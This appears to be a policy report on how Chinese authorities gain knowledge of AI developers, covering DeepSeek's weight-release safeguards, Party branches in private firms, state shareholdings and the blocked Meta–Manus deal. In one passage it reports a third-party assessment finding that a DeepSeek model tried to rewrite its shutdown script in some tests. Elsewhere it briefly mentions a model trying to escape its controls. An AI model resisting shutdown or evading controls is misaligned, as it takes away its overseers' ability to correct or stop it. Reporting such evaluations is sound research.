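Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the safety filters used in its online service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The filters run on the company's servers, so people who download a model do not get them. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

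DeepSeek's own committee decides whether to release L2 and L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from teams such as management, security, law, products and operations. Some of them presumably want the model released. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek does keep the staff who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

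Press accounts of the policy don't mention government approval or a duty to send test results to the state, although public online services still need the CAC's acceptance. Each model's published documentation will include a statement about the risks DeepSeek evaluated, but DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of L3 models. Officials who rely on the published statement will get the same information as the public, on the same day.

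The L3 record would be far more useful to the security services. It would put level 3 knowledge in writing by documenting that an unreleased model matched the best in the world at, say, cyberattacks. The security services could try to obtain it under the data law, and they know what to ask for because DeepSeek has announced that it keeps such records.

DeepSeek's committee has the same name and minimum size as the committees in the April measures, so the company probably set it up with those rules in mind. But the rules require members from other organisations, whereas Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. Hacking and biological weapons are two of DeepSeek's main concerns, but neither is on the government's list. A new chatbot model would probably be on the list anyway because of its influence on public opinion, but DeepSeek could register the project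 without mentioning how well the model can hack.

Some test results become public. DeepSeek commissioned the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) from Concordia AI, a private evaluator, and did not revise or veto the findings. In one test, ChinaTechNews reports, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them. Both Chinese and foreign officials can read the assessment. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, cites unnamed sources who say that DeepSeek also carried out its own risk evaluation and kept the results private. The date and scope of that evaluation are unknown, and it is unclear whether any official saw the results.

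### Little sign of enforcement

None of MIIT's explanation of the AI measures, Geopolitechs' analysis or the press coverage of DeepSeek's policy mentions a developer that has registered a project, undergone an inspection or received a penalty. There may be registrations that nobody has publicised, because three deadlines for annual reports have passed since the 2023 measures took effect.

DeepSeek's committee gives some reason for doubt, because Yicai Global calls it "newly established" three years after the original rule. Until then, DeepSeek may have used another organisation's committee, as the measures allow, decided that its research was not "sensitive", or ignored the rule without consequences.

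The penalties are also vague. The AI measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws, including the data law, whose fines are small. Under the 2023 measures, companies are primarily responsible for investigating their own violations.

In May 2026 MIIT started a pilot programme in selected provinces to explore how to put AI ethics review into practice, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The first annual reports since the AI measures took effect are due by 31 March 2027.

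## Party organisations inside AI companies

The outside members of a company's ethics committee may not disclose its technical secrets without permission. Communist Party members on the company's staff, however, belong to an organisation that is expected to report to superiors outside the company. Some of the engineers who train models presumably attend Party meetings, so in principle the Party has sources close to the research.

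### Three members are enough

Article 30 of the Party constitution (English text in China Daily, 2023) requires every enterprise with three or more full Party members to have a Party organisation. The owner does not have to consent. Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023) supports the rule by obliging companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities, such as a room and time off for meetings.

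Few developers could stay below three Party members. Suppose the start-up behind Heron, the invented chatbot, has 200 employees. At NetEase, a large internet company, 1,331 of 30,000 employees were Party members in 2023. At that rate, the start-up would have about nine. At CVTE, an electronics manufacturer in Guangzhou, about 1,700 of 6,000 employees were members, which would give the start-up about 57.

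A branch is the basic unit and deals directly with its members. In a larger company, a committee usually directs several branches, and NetEase's committee has 22. The Party constitution doesn't set the number of members at which a branch becomes a committee. The change depends on the work and the number of members, and a higher Party body has to approve it.

Depending on the place, the higher body may be the Party committee of an industrial park or a committee for private business that shares its staff with the local market regulator. Since 2023 the Party's Central Social Work Department has coordinated this work nationally. None of these bodies specialises in AI.

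Article 33 gives the organisation much less power in a private company than in a state-owned one. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major issues, so it has to see the plans. In a private company, the organisation carries out Party policy, checks that the company obeys the law, leads the trade union and looks after the interests of "all parties". It has no role in business decisions under the article, so a Party secretary cannot cite the article as grounds for seeing a research budget.

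### Study sessions and content checks

Much of a branch's routine consists of studying Party documents and Xi Jinping's speeches, considering membership applications and organising charity work, which have little to do with the company's products. CVTE's organisation, for example, donates teaching equipment to poorer areas. Members who take no part for six months without good reason lose their membership.

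Some Party organisations also check what their company publishes. During the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022, a team at NetEase reviewed news content under the guidance of the Party committee and made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. A similar team at an AI developer could check a chatbot's answers, but that would mostly duplicate the CAC's tests.

Article 10 of the Party constitution requires lower Party organisations to report on "their work" to higher ones, and requires the two levels to exchange information. A branch's own work consists of meetings, recruitment and donations. The Party increasingly collects this information through apps, which help organisers find inactive branches and members.

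News about research would have to travel the same route. Suppose one of Heron's engineers mentions at a branch meeting that AI agents now run most of the company's experiments. The secretary has to think this worth including in a report about Party work. A district official, who also reads reports from restaurants and furniture factories, has to see why it matters and send it to the city or the province. Someone there has to pass it to an agency that deals with AI. The news could easily get lost even if everyone is honest.

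Requests from above could produce information faster. A provincial leader who had heard a rumour about Heron could have someone question the Party members on its staff, who are subject to Party discipline. *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson 2023) describes the Party's disciplinary apparatus as the main instrument of its control over private companies. But these requests, like those under the intelligence law, depend on someone knowing what to ask.

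### Counting the organisations

At the end of 2017, 73 per cent of private companies had a Party organisation, up from 21 per cent in 2010 and 6 per cent in 2003. These figures come from the Party's Organization Department, which manages its personnel and branches, and the 2017 figure is from the department's statistical bulletin for that year. Shine's *Party membership at 89.56m by 2017-end* gives the department's 2017 total as 4.57 million primary-level organisations. The Hangzhou government's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026) gives a total of more than 5.43 million at the end of 2025. Both totals include organisations in villages and government offices, so they are a poor guide to private companies.

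The percentages make party organisations look more common than they are, because the department counts only companies above a certain size. In 2010 it counted 2.6 million of the sector's 18 million businesses. The 21 per cent of those that had an organisation, about 550,000 companies, made up only 3 per cent of the sector. Some companies also share a branch with others, for instance in the same office building. In Shandong province, joint branches covered about half of the companies that organisers were trying to reach.

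The Chinese Private Enterprise Survey, which the Party's United Front department helps to run, is a better guide to the large internet companies. In 2020, 92 per cent of the 500 largest private companies had a Party organisation.

### The Party in company charters

A company can have a Party organisation without giving it any formal power. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) examined how many listed companies had written the Party into their charters, the documents that set out how a company is run.

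In 2015 China's leaders launched a policy of writing a formal role for the Party into the charters of state-owned companies, and a template with ten model provisions followed in 2017. Some provisions are symbolic, such as a reference to the Party constitution. Others give the Party a say in appointments or decisions, and the strongest effectively place it above the board of directors. The policy did not apply to private companies.

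Between 2015 and 2018, about 90 per cent of listed state-owned companies amended their charters as required, and nearly 6 per cent of listed private companies did so without being required to. Lin and Milhaupt acknowledge that these rates are not far from the 100 and 0 per cent one might expect if the Party could simply dictate to state-owned companies and private companies were free of political pressure. Private companies were most likely to make the amendments if their directors or chief executives had political connections, and those that did mostly chose symbolic provisions. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that these companies wanted to show loyalty without giving the Party an established role in management.

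By 2022 the practice of writing the Party into company charters had spread to nearly half of listed private companies, according to documents in Juchao, a public database of company disclosures. About 82 per cent of those companies used standard wording based on the Company Law, and the other 18 per cent gave the Party more than that wording does.

The articles of association of companies listed abroad do not reliably show whether those companies have Party organisations. NetEase, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, told American investors in its 2022 annual report that its articles contained no Party charter and that no Party official sat on its board. Yet it had had a Party committee since 2013.

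### Secretaries with another job

Party members in a private company elect their secretary, often a manager, and a higher Party body has to approve the result. In a letter to the US securities regulator, Lin and Milhaupt explain that the Party has made it formal policy for people to hold executive and Party committee posts at once.

Managers at four private companies in Guangdong province described their arrangements in interviews in September 2023:

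| Company | Party secretary's other job | Role of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| CVTE (electronics) | Chief strategic resources officer | Helps shape company culture; committee members hold matching management posts |
| NetEase (internet services) | One of twelve vice-presidents | Guides content checks; no say in commercial decisions, according to the company |
| Haoyuan (tourism) | Vice-president and director of arts and decorations | Study sessions and joint events |
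| Lion TCR (biotechnology) | Not stated; no top managers on the committee | A "symbolic function", according to the chief executive |

None of these companies is a leading AI developer, and managers may play down the Party's role when speaking to foreigners. But the table shows how much the Party secretary's access can vary. A secretary who is also a vice-president of a developer might well know about an unreleased model, while one who is a director of decorations probably would not.

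Executives are often the people best placed to inform the Party, but they also have reasons to keep quiet, since the company pays their salaries and may suffer if officials learn of a setback or a risky experiment. CVTE has a deputy secretary with no other job in the company, who should be more independent but is less likely to hear about research through ordinary work.

Company funding and family ties can also weaken a Party organisation's independence. In Weihai, a city in Shandong, 47 per cent of Party organisations in private companies received all their funding from the company. At one Shanghai firm with 38 employees, three of the four Party members were investors, and the secretary was the main owner's elder brother. Because of such family ties, the cities of Wenzhou and Ningbo refuse to approve an organisation if more than half of its members belong to one family.

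The Party also sends outsiders into companies. In 2017 Shandong had 34,967 "Party-building instructors", who dealt with 83,409 private companies. These instructors do not depend on the company for their salary, but their task is to strengthen its Party organisation, and they would need technical training to follow an AI developer's research.

### The AI developers

According to Johnson, Alibaba and its financial affiliate Ant have complex Party organisations. ByteDance has one too, but its structure is harder to make out. Companies rarely mention these bodies in documents for investors, and Johnson warns that much of the public information about them is impossible to verify independently.

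Tencent and Baidu are too large to fall below the three-member threshold, but their size reveals little about how their Party organisations work or what they report. In 2018, employees of leading e-commerce, entertainment and social media platforms told Zaagman, an executive coach who writes about Chinese companies, of a growing emphasis on the chief executive's role as head of the company's Party committee. If the same is true of an AI developer, the person who reports to the Party also decides what the company tells everyone else.

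Zaagman also quotes Wang Xiaochuan, who then headed the Tencent-backed search engine Sogou and later founded the AI developer Baichuan. Wang expected companies and the state to be "fused together", and thought entrepreneurs might have to accept a Party committee or a state investor. The investor's director would have a seat on the board, which a Party secretary does not automatically get.

The three-member rule also applies to DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, but it is unclear how active any Party organisations in these companies are. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) examines how DeepSeek and Zhipu adapt to the state's priorities and does not mention Party organisations inside either company. It attributes the companies' behaviour to the state's control of resources such as computing power. In this account, the founders work out what Beijing wants without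 needing a Party secretary to tell them.

### Eyes or a badge of loyalty?

Johnson sees Party organisations as part of a system for absorbing private business. He argues that companies are "fused with the party-state" and no longer private in any meaningful sense. On this view, a branch in an AI company would keep the Party informed about the company, and its secretary's second job would help by giving the Party a source in senior management.

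Some evidence supports this reading. In 2012 the Organization Department asked private companies to seek guidance from local Party leaders on important management decisions, which they could hardly do without revealing their plans. Tax and environmental offices have also worked with Party organisations in companies. But much of Johnson's argument is about control. He lists surveillance among the aims the Party pursues through companies, which does not show that the Party closely watches their research.

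Lin and Milhaupt's findings suggest that many private companies use the Party's presence to advertise their loyalty. According to Zaagman, one financial technology founder told the Financial Times that Party work had "always been very good for corporate development". Nye and Sun describe public declarations of support as a condition of continued access to cheap computing power, state customers and regulatory approval. In March 2025 the city of Shenzhen gave more than 40 AI and robotics companies nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers for training models.

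Resistance from owners also suggests that some branches are not effective observers. Around 2007, organisers in one prefecture of Hebei province targeted 360 private companies, but only nine owners came forward willingly. The authorities withheld approvals from companies without a Party presence. An owner who accepts a branch to get a permit has good reason to keep it away from anything important.

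The signalling reading fits most private companies better, although the largest may be exceptions because their Party committees include senior managers. But signalling can still inform officials. A founder who wants subsidised computing power has good reason to tell local leaders about a breakthrough, and may even exaggerate it, but has much less reason to mention a failed training run or a model that tried to escape its controls. Officials would then hear mostly good news, and only when it suited the company to share it.

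### Is research reported?

There is little evidence that Party organisations report technical progress. Article 32 does not mention research results. The tasks it gives Party organisations include spotting and recommending talented people, recruiting members and finding out what people think of the Party and its work. Through these tasks, a higher Party body could learn who a developer's best engineers are, which is knowledge about staff at level 2. Neither Zaagman nor Nye and Sun give an example of a branch reporting an unreleased model's abilities or the pace of research.

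Reports of that kind could exist without outsiders knowing. Even the Party may not know much about its own branches. During an investigation in 1996, Shenzhen's Organization Department discovered an irregular and oversized branch at Huawei, which now makes AI chips. The branch became a proper committee four years later, reputedly the first in a private company.

The Party could get better information without a new law by telling its secretaries at AI companies to report twice a year on their company's strongest unreleased model and on how much of its research AI agents carry out. In principle, these reports would provide knowledge at levels 3 and 4. But many of the secretaries would be executives of the companies they were reporting on, and officials would need some way to check their answers.

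## State shareholdings, from ByteDance's 1 per cent to the AI start-ups

The Chinese state owns small stakes in many companies that develop AI. What it learns from them depends on which legal entity it has bought into and what rights came with the shares. If the shares come with a board seat, the state shareholder can give that seat to an official. Unlike many Party secretaries in private companies, a state shareholder does not depend on the company for a salary.

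### One per cent of ByteDance

On 30 April 2021 ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, sold a 1 per cent stake to a company called WangTouZhongWen. Bloomberg News' *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021) names the buyer's three state owners:

- the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls;
- China Media Group, the national broadcaster;
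- the investment arm of the Beijing municipal government.

The buyer paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The subsidiary was raising its registered capital, the sum its owners formally commit, to 200 million yuan, and the buyer contributed 1 per cent of that. The rights attached to the shares were worth far more than the shares themselves, and the price was a token one for part of a company that holds the licences for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao.

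The main right was one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. Wu Shugang, the official who took it, had spent most of his public career in propaganda, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*. He had also run the CAC division that supervised online commentary. The Financial Times reported in January 2023, in an article that The Irish Times also carried, that company documents gave Wu a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay.

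The other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters, but he had special powers over content. The company could not appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, in effect the chief censor, without his approval. He could also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair. The board had to meet at least once a quarter, and whenever he proposed a meeting.

### Special management shares

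Chinese officials call such a holding a special management share, and foreign newspapers usually call it a golden share. State bodies have used these shares since 2015 to influence private news and content companies. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to demand at least 1 per cent of a company, a board seat and the right to review content. The ByteDance deal followed that advice closely.

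| Company | Where the state bought 1 per cent | Buyer | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo (social media) | Main domestic unit | China Internet Investment Fund | 2020 |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | WangTouZhongWen | 2021 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | Key mainland company | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 2022 |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | A company under the CAC's investment fund | 2023 |

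Two people involved in the Alibaba deal told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at the video site Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The unit, Guangzhou Lujiao, appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. A different subsidiary, Alibaba's cloud business, is behind Qwen, so Guangzhou Lujiao's directors have no obvious way to monitor Alibaba's models.

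In January 2023, Tencent was still negotiating the state's purchase of a stake in one of its main Chinese subsidiaries. It wanted a buyer from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the Beijing fund that had invested in ByteDance and Alibaba. Bilibili, a video platform in Shanghai, was also pushing for a buyer from its own city. Both companies evidently expected a local shareholder to be easier to deal with.

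Analysts disagreed about how much the ByteDance stake mattered. Ivan Platonov of the research company EqualOcean told Nikkei Asia that new technology companies were in many ways "a black box" to the state, and that regulators wanted to supervise them from inside. Jeffrey Towson, a former professor at Peking University, thought the 1 per cent stake changed little because the state can control Chinese media without owning any of it. Both may be right, since the stake could help regulators see what the company was doing without giving them much more control over it.

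### What a director may see

Under China's Company Law, the board decides a company's business and investment plans, so a director can expect to see the papers for those decisions. A proposal to spend a billion yuan on a data centre, for example, would probably come before the board. The law does not give an individual director a general right to search the company's files or question its engineers. It also forbids directors to disclose company secrets without authorisation, although a company might hesitate to enforce this against an official.

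Article 57 lets a shareholder in a limited liability company read and copy the company's charter, shareholder register, minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports. A shareholder who gives a reason may also ask to inspect the accounting books and vouchers, but the company may refuse if it has good grounds to suspect an improper purpose. These documents would reveal a good deal about spending, which is level 2 knowledge, but would not normally include test results for an unreleased model.

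A director also sees only the company whose board he sits on. ByteDance said in 2021 that the Beijing subsidiary related only to some of its video and information platforms in China. It later said that the unit had no "visibility or input" into the group's global operations. In 2022 executives renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service, partly to distance Wu from the global products, two people told the Financial Times.

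It is unclear which ByteDance company employs the people who build its AI models. Published accounts of the Beijing unit mention licences, news, publishing and video production, but not model development. If the researchers work for a sister company, Wu's seat gave him no right to see their plans. He might still have learned something when the Beijing unit adopted one of their models, and executives may have been reluctant to refuse an informal question from a CAC appointee. But his strongest formal powers concerned what users see, which is level 1.

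### State money in the start-ups

The AI start-ups have a different kind of state shareholder, government funds that invest much as private funds do, usually without a special management share. A fund's name may not be on the share register, because a city can invest in a fund that invests in a partnership that buys the shares.

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced these ownership chains to their ends in August 2026 and calculated each owner's indirect share. For example, if a city owns 20 per cent of a fund and the fund owns 10 per cent of a developer, the city's indirect share of the developer is 2 per cent.

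| Developer | Share traced to government bodies | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 18.1 per cent, through 18 bodies | Yang Zhilin, the founder, with 51.8 per cent |
| Zhipu | 4.9 per cent, plus 3.5 per cent held by Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2 per cent |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 per cent, held by a national AI fund | Liang Wenfeng, the founder, with 81.6 per cent |
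| MiniMax | No figure given | Yan Junjie, a co-founder, with 72.1 per cent of the votes when the company listed |

The Zhipu figures come from its listing prospectus, and WireScreen calculated most of the others. They cover the Chinese operating companies, except for MiniMax, where they cover the whole listed group. Some developers also have a holding company abroad, whose shareholders do not appear in Chinese filings. Beijing has been pressing companies to give up these structures, in addition to limiting foreign buyers. StepFun, a developer in Shanghai, dismantled its own in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same. As companies give up these structures, officials will be able to see more fully in the Chinese register who owns the developers.

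Moonshot's register lists 13 direct shareholders and no government body, but state bodies own stakes indirectly through those shareholders. The largest of these state owners is the National Council for Social Security Fund, the national pension reserve, with 7.4 per cent. The Shenzhen finance bureau has 2.7 per cent, and the smallest have 0.1 per cent each. WireScreen counts state enterprises (4.5 per cent) and government guidance funds (3.6 per cent) separately.

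Neither WireScreen nor the press accounts of these investments mention a state-appointed director at any of the four start-ups, or a special right to information about research. Such rights could exist in private shareholder agreements. Zhipu and MiniMax have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, and a state shareholder can learn about as much from their published accounts as anyone else can.

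### How Liang kept the votes

DeepSeek is the best test of whether investing in a developer gives the investor knowledge of it, because it went from no outside investors to dozens within a few months. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* reports that Liang raised his personal stake from 1 to 34 per cent before the first funding round and held all the voting rights.

The first round, in June 2026, raised about 51 billion yuan. In May the press had reported that the state's semiconductor fund was in talks to lead it (Cheng 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*). In the end Liang put in about 20 billion and Tencent about 10 billion. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund contributed 980 million, less than 2 per cent of the total.

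Most investors could not buy shares in DeepSeek directly. They had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and agree not to sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The only exception was the national AI fund, which bought its shares directly and kept its voting rights, though its 0.28 per cent stake gave it little voting power.

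DeepSeek started a second funding round in July. On 30 October the American technology publication The Information reported that the round had raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan. State investors provided about 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in the first round, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relayed the report. The state investors included the national AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the securities firms CICC and Citic Securities.

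Again the investors put their money into a partnership and received no votes, as 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reported. The updated register has only five shareholders, which 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists:

| Shareholder in November 2026 | Share | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en partnership | 49.70 per cent | Mostly Liang's, judging by his total holding |
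| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60 per cent | Liang's |
| Hangzhou Chengyan partnership | 17.27 per cent | Second-round investors' |
| Hangzhou Chengli partnership | 7.04 per cent | First-round investors' |
| National AI fund | 0.39 per cent | The state's |

Liang's total interest, direct and indirect, has fallen to about 67.4 per cent, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Dilution by the new shares would alone reduce WireScreen's figure of 81.6 per cent to almost exactly that, so he does not seem to have sold any shares. A company he owns 99 per cent of runs both of the investors' partnerships, so he casts the votes attached to their shares as well as his own.

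### Checking the October figures

Yicai Global pointed out that the company filing does not give the size of the second round, but the records allow a rough check of the reported 105.5 billion yuan. The new capital makes up 17.4 per cent of the company, which would be worth about 107 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion.

The leaked figure of 27 per cent for the state's share of the round is plausible. Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan for 9.57 per cent of the second-round partnership, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion for the partnership. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) gives the other investors' percentages, which imply about 8 billion yuan each from China Mobile and Citic Securities, 5 billion from a fund linked to China Life, 3 billion from China Telecom and 2 billion in total from two CICC vehicles. With 1 billion from the national AI fund, these investments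 come to 27 billion, or about 26 per cent of the round. Other funds on the list may also contain state money, which would raise the share.

This money bought the state investors little influence. Together they have an economic interest of about 4.7 per cent in DeepSeek, but only the national AI fund's 0.39 per cent carries votes. Some state investors appear to have disliked the terms. One platform employee told 杨 that a state investor had stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure.

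### What the investors learn

The national AI fund is a direct shareholder, so it should have the rights in Article 57, including access to board resolutions and financial reports. China Mobile and the other state investors are members of a partnership, which is the shareholder in their place. Liang's company runs the partnership, so they depend largely on what he chooses to pass on.

First-round investors were to receive "preferential financial information", according to TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round*. 杨 reports that participants in the second round could get relatively little material about DeepSeek. Some investors asked for better terms and were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted investors, and turned down at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Investors with so little bargaining power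 are unlikely to insist on seeing the next model's test results.

Financial information is still useful. 钛媒体 reports that in the first seven months of 2026 DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan and spent 11 billion on AI infrastructure. By October, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China. The whole 11 billion would have bought about 580 of these servers, with some 4,600 chips. DeepSeek must have spent part of the money on other things, and it already had older chips, so this is not an estimate of what it owns. But an official with the full accounts could use the actual invoices to get a fair picture of its computing power.

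Others besides state investors can do such sums. In July a listed luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, had to disclose in a public filing an indirect investment by one of its subsidiaries. The filing offered "a rare glimpse" of DeepSeek's finances, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek's managers also told investors that the company would put fundamental research ahead of quick profits, and that Liang promised in at least one meeting to keep developing open-source models while working towards artificial general intelligence. A state fund can learn from this what DeepSeek is aiming for, but not how far it has got or how much of the work its own models do.

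A state investor may learn more about a developer by doing business with it than by holding its shares. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that state investors bring computing power and data as well as capital. China Mobile, which has a large cloud business, has invested in both Moonshot and DeepSeek. If it rents servers to a developer, it can see how many the developer uses and when demand jumps, perhaps because of a large training run. It could compare two competitors this way, but it would still have to guess what they were training.

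The planned stock market listing could reveal even more. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare it and intends to submit a prospectus by the end of 2026, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. A securities firm preparing a listing has to examine the company's accounts, contracts, technology and legal risks, and can insist on answers because the listing depends on them. Citic Securities is also one of the largest state investors in the second round. It could learn far more as an adviser than as an investor, although it would have a duty to keep much of this confidential.

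Private companies may have just as broad a view. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups that WireScreen examined (the four above and StepFun), whereas no single state fund in the analysis has a stake in all five. Tencent also develops competing models, so its engineers know which questions to ask.

### Central funds and city funds

The state shareholders in these registers are separate bodies with different aims. At Moonshot, two central bodies, the pension reserve and the State Council's commission for state-owned assets, together hold 8.7 per cent. Provinces, cities and districts, including Shenzhen, Shanghai and Yangzhou in Jiangsu province, hold the state's other 9.4 per cent.

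The central investors also have different aims. The pension reserve needs returns to pay pensions, and can judge an investment by its price without knowing how a model works. The national AI fund has a strategic purpose, and Fortune describes it as one of the vehicles leading Beijing's efforts in the sector. If any state investor has both a reason to follow DeepSeek's research and someone to report it to, it is probably this fund.

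Cities and provinces often invest to promote local growth. Shanghai state investors and Pudong Venture Capital joined StepFun's funding round in January 2026, and a fund under Shanghai's Guosheng Group bought into Moonshot, as did the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund. A city that has backed a developer may hope for jobs, tax revenue and a successful listing, so its officials have little reason to tell the central government that the company has fallen behind or lost control of an experiment, even if they visit it often and know it well.

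Even if every owner reported honestly, someone would have to put the reports together. The 18 government bodies behind Moonshot invested through different funds, and some may know little more about the company than its latest valuation. No single document gives their combined share, so WireScreen had to calculate it from public filings. A central office could do the same, but it would learn only who owned Moonshot.

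### The congressional account

American politicians have drawn stronger conclusions from the same investments. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and that developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The two Republican chairmen who co-wrote the report want American companies to stop relying on Chinese models, so it is best read as one side's case.

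Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that, besides the classified briefings, the report drew on hearings, agency advisories and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere. These American companies can explain why they use Chinese models, but they don't necessarily know who finances the developers.

The share registers only partly support the claim about money. The claim fits Moonshot fairly well, and has fitted DeepSeek since its second round. But in June the state supplied only about 1 billion of the 51 billion yuan DeepSeek raised, while Liang supplied twenty times as much. MiniMax's largest outside shareholder is Alibaba, with 12.6 per cent, and WireScreen lists no government holding in the company. Shareholders' votes therefore do not explain whatever control Beijing may have over these developers.

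## The blocked sale of Manus and the security review of foreign investment

State funds have few votes in China's AI start-ups, but the government can still stop a founder from selling one to a foreign company. In April 2026 the NDRC's review office ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, which it had bought four months earlier. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding or market research by itself.

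Manus trains no models of its own, so it is not strictly a developer. Its software runs on Western language models, as Crellin (2026) explains in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The case is therefore a better test of whether officials notice an AI company leaving than of what they know about model training.

### From Beijing to Singapore

Engineers at a Beijing company called Butterfly Effect built the early version of Manus, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal publisher Chambers. A Singapore company, also called Butterfly Effect, was set up in about 2023. When Manus appeared in March 2025, Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The American investment firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million funding round.

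That summer the company moved from Beijing to Singapore. Fortune (2026) reports that it announced the move in July, though some accounts date the move itself to June. It kept about 40 core members of its mainland Chinese staff of more than 120 and moved them to Singapore, according to Chinese media reports summarised by Asia Times. It also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website.

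On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was "joining Meta". Neither company disclosed a price, and press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The deal closed that month, and Meta began building Manus into its own products.

On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM announced an assessment of the deal, which Digital Policy Alert lists as the first official step. The ministry said it would work with other departments to check the deal against the rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) describes several ministries intervening within two weeks of news of the deal.

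In March the NDRC summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the travel restriction as guidance, not a formal ban, and MOFCOM said in April that it was not aware of the matter.

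On 27 April, the review office prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The one-sentence order gives no reasons and does not name Meta. Meta said that its purchase had complied with the law. In July, Singapore's government said that China had not broken any local laws, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026).

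On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again. It said it would delete some users' data from the period since it joined Meta on 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to make copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

### How the review works

The *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), in force since January 2021, set the rules for these reviews. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Commerce issued the measures and jointly lead the review office.

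The rules do not name the other members. The law firm WilmerHale (2020) described the mechanism as a multi-agency body like CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. Pekingnology's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules* speculates that the office brings in other ministries depending on the industry. It is therefore unclear whether the CAC, MIIT or the security services see the papers when the office reviews an AI company.

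The buyer or the Chinese party must declare certain deals in advance, whatever the price. These are deals that concern defence, and deals that give a foreign investor control of a company in another sector important to national security, such as information technology or "key technologies". An investor has control if it holds a stake of 50 per cent or more, or a smaller one that gives it major influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

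Suppose a Japanese company offers to buy 30 per cent of the start-up behind Heron, the invented chatbot, and the contract lets it choose the head of research. That would probably count as control. The parties would have to submit a declaration identifying the buyer and the deal, the investment plan, an explanation of whether the deal affects national security, and anything else the office requires. The review then has up to three stages:

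| Stage | Time limit | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial check | 15 working days | No review needed, or start a general review |
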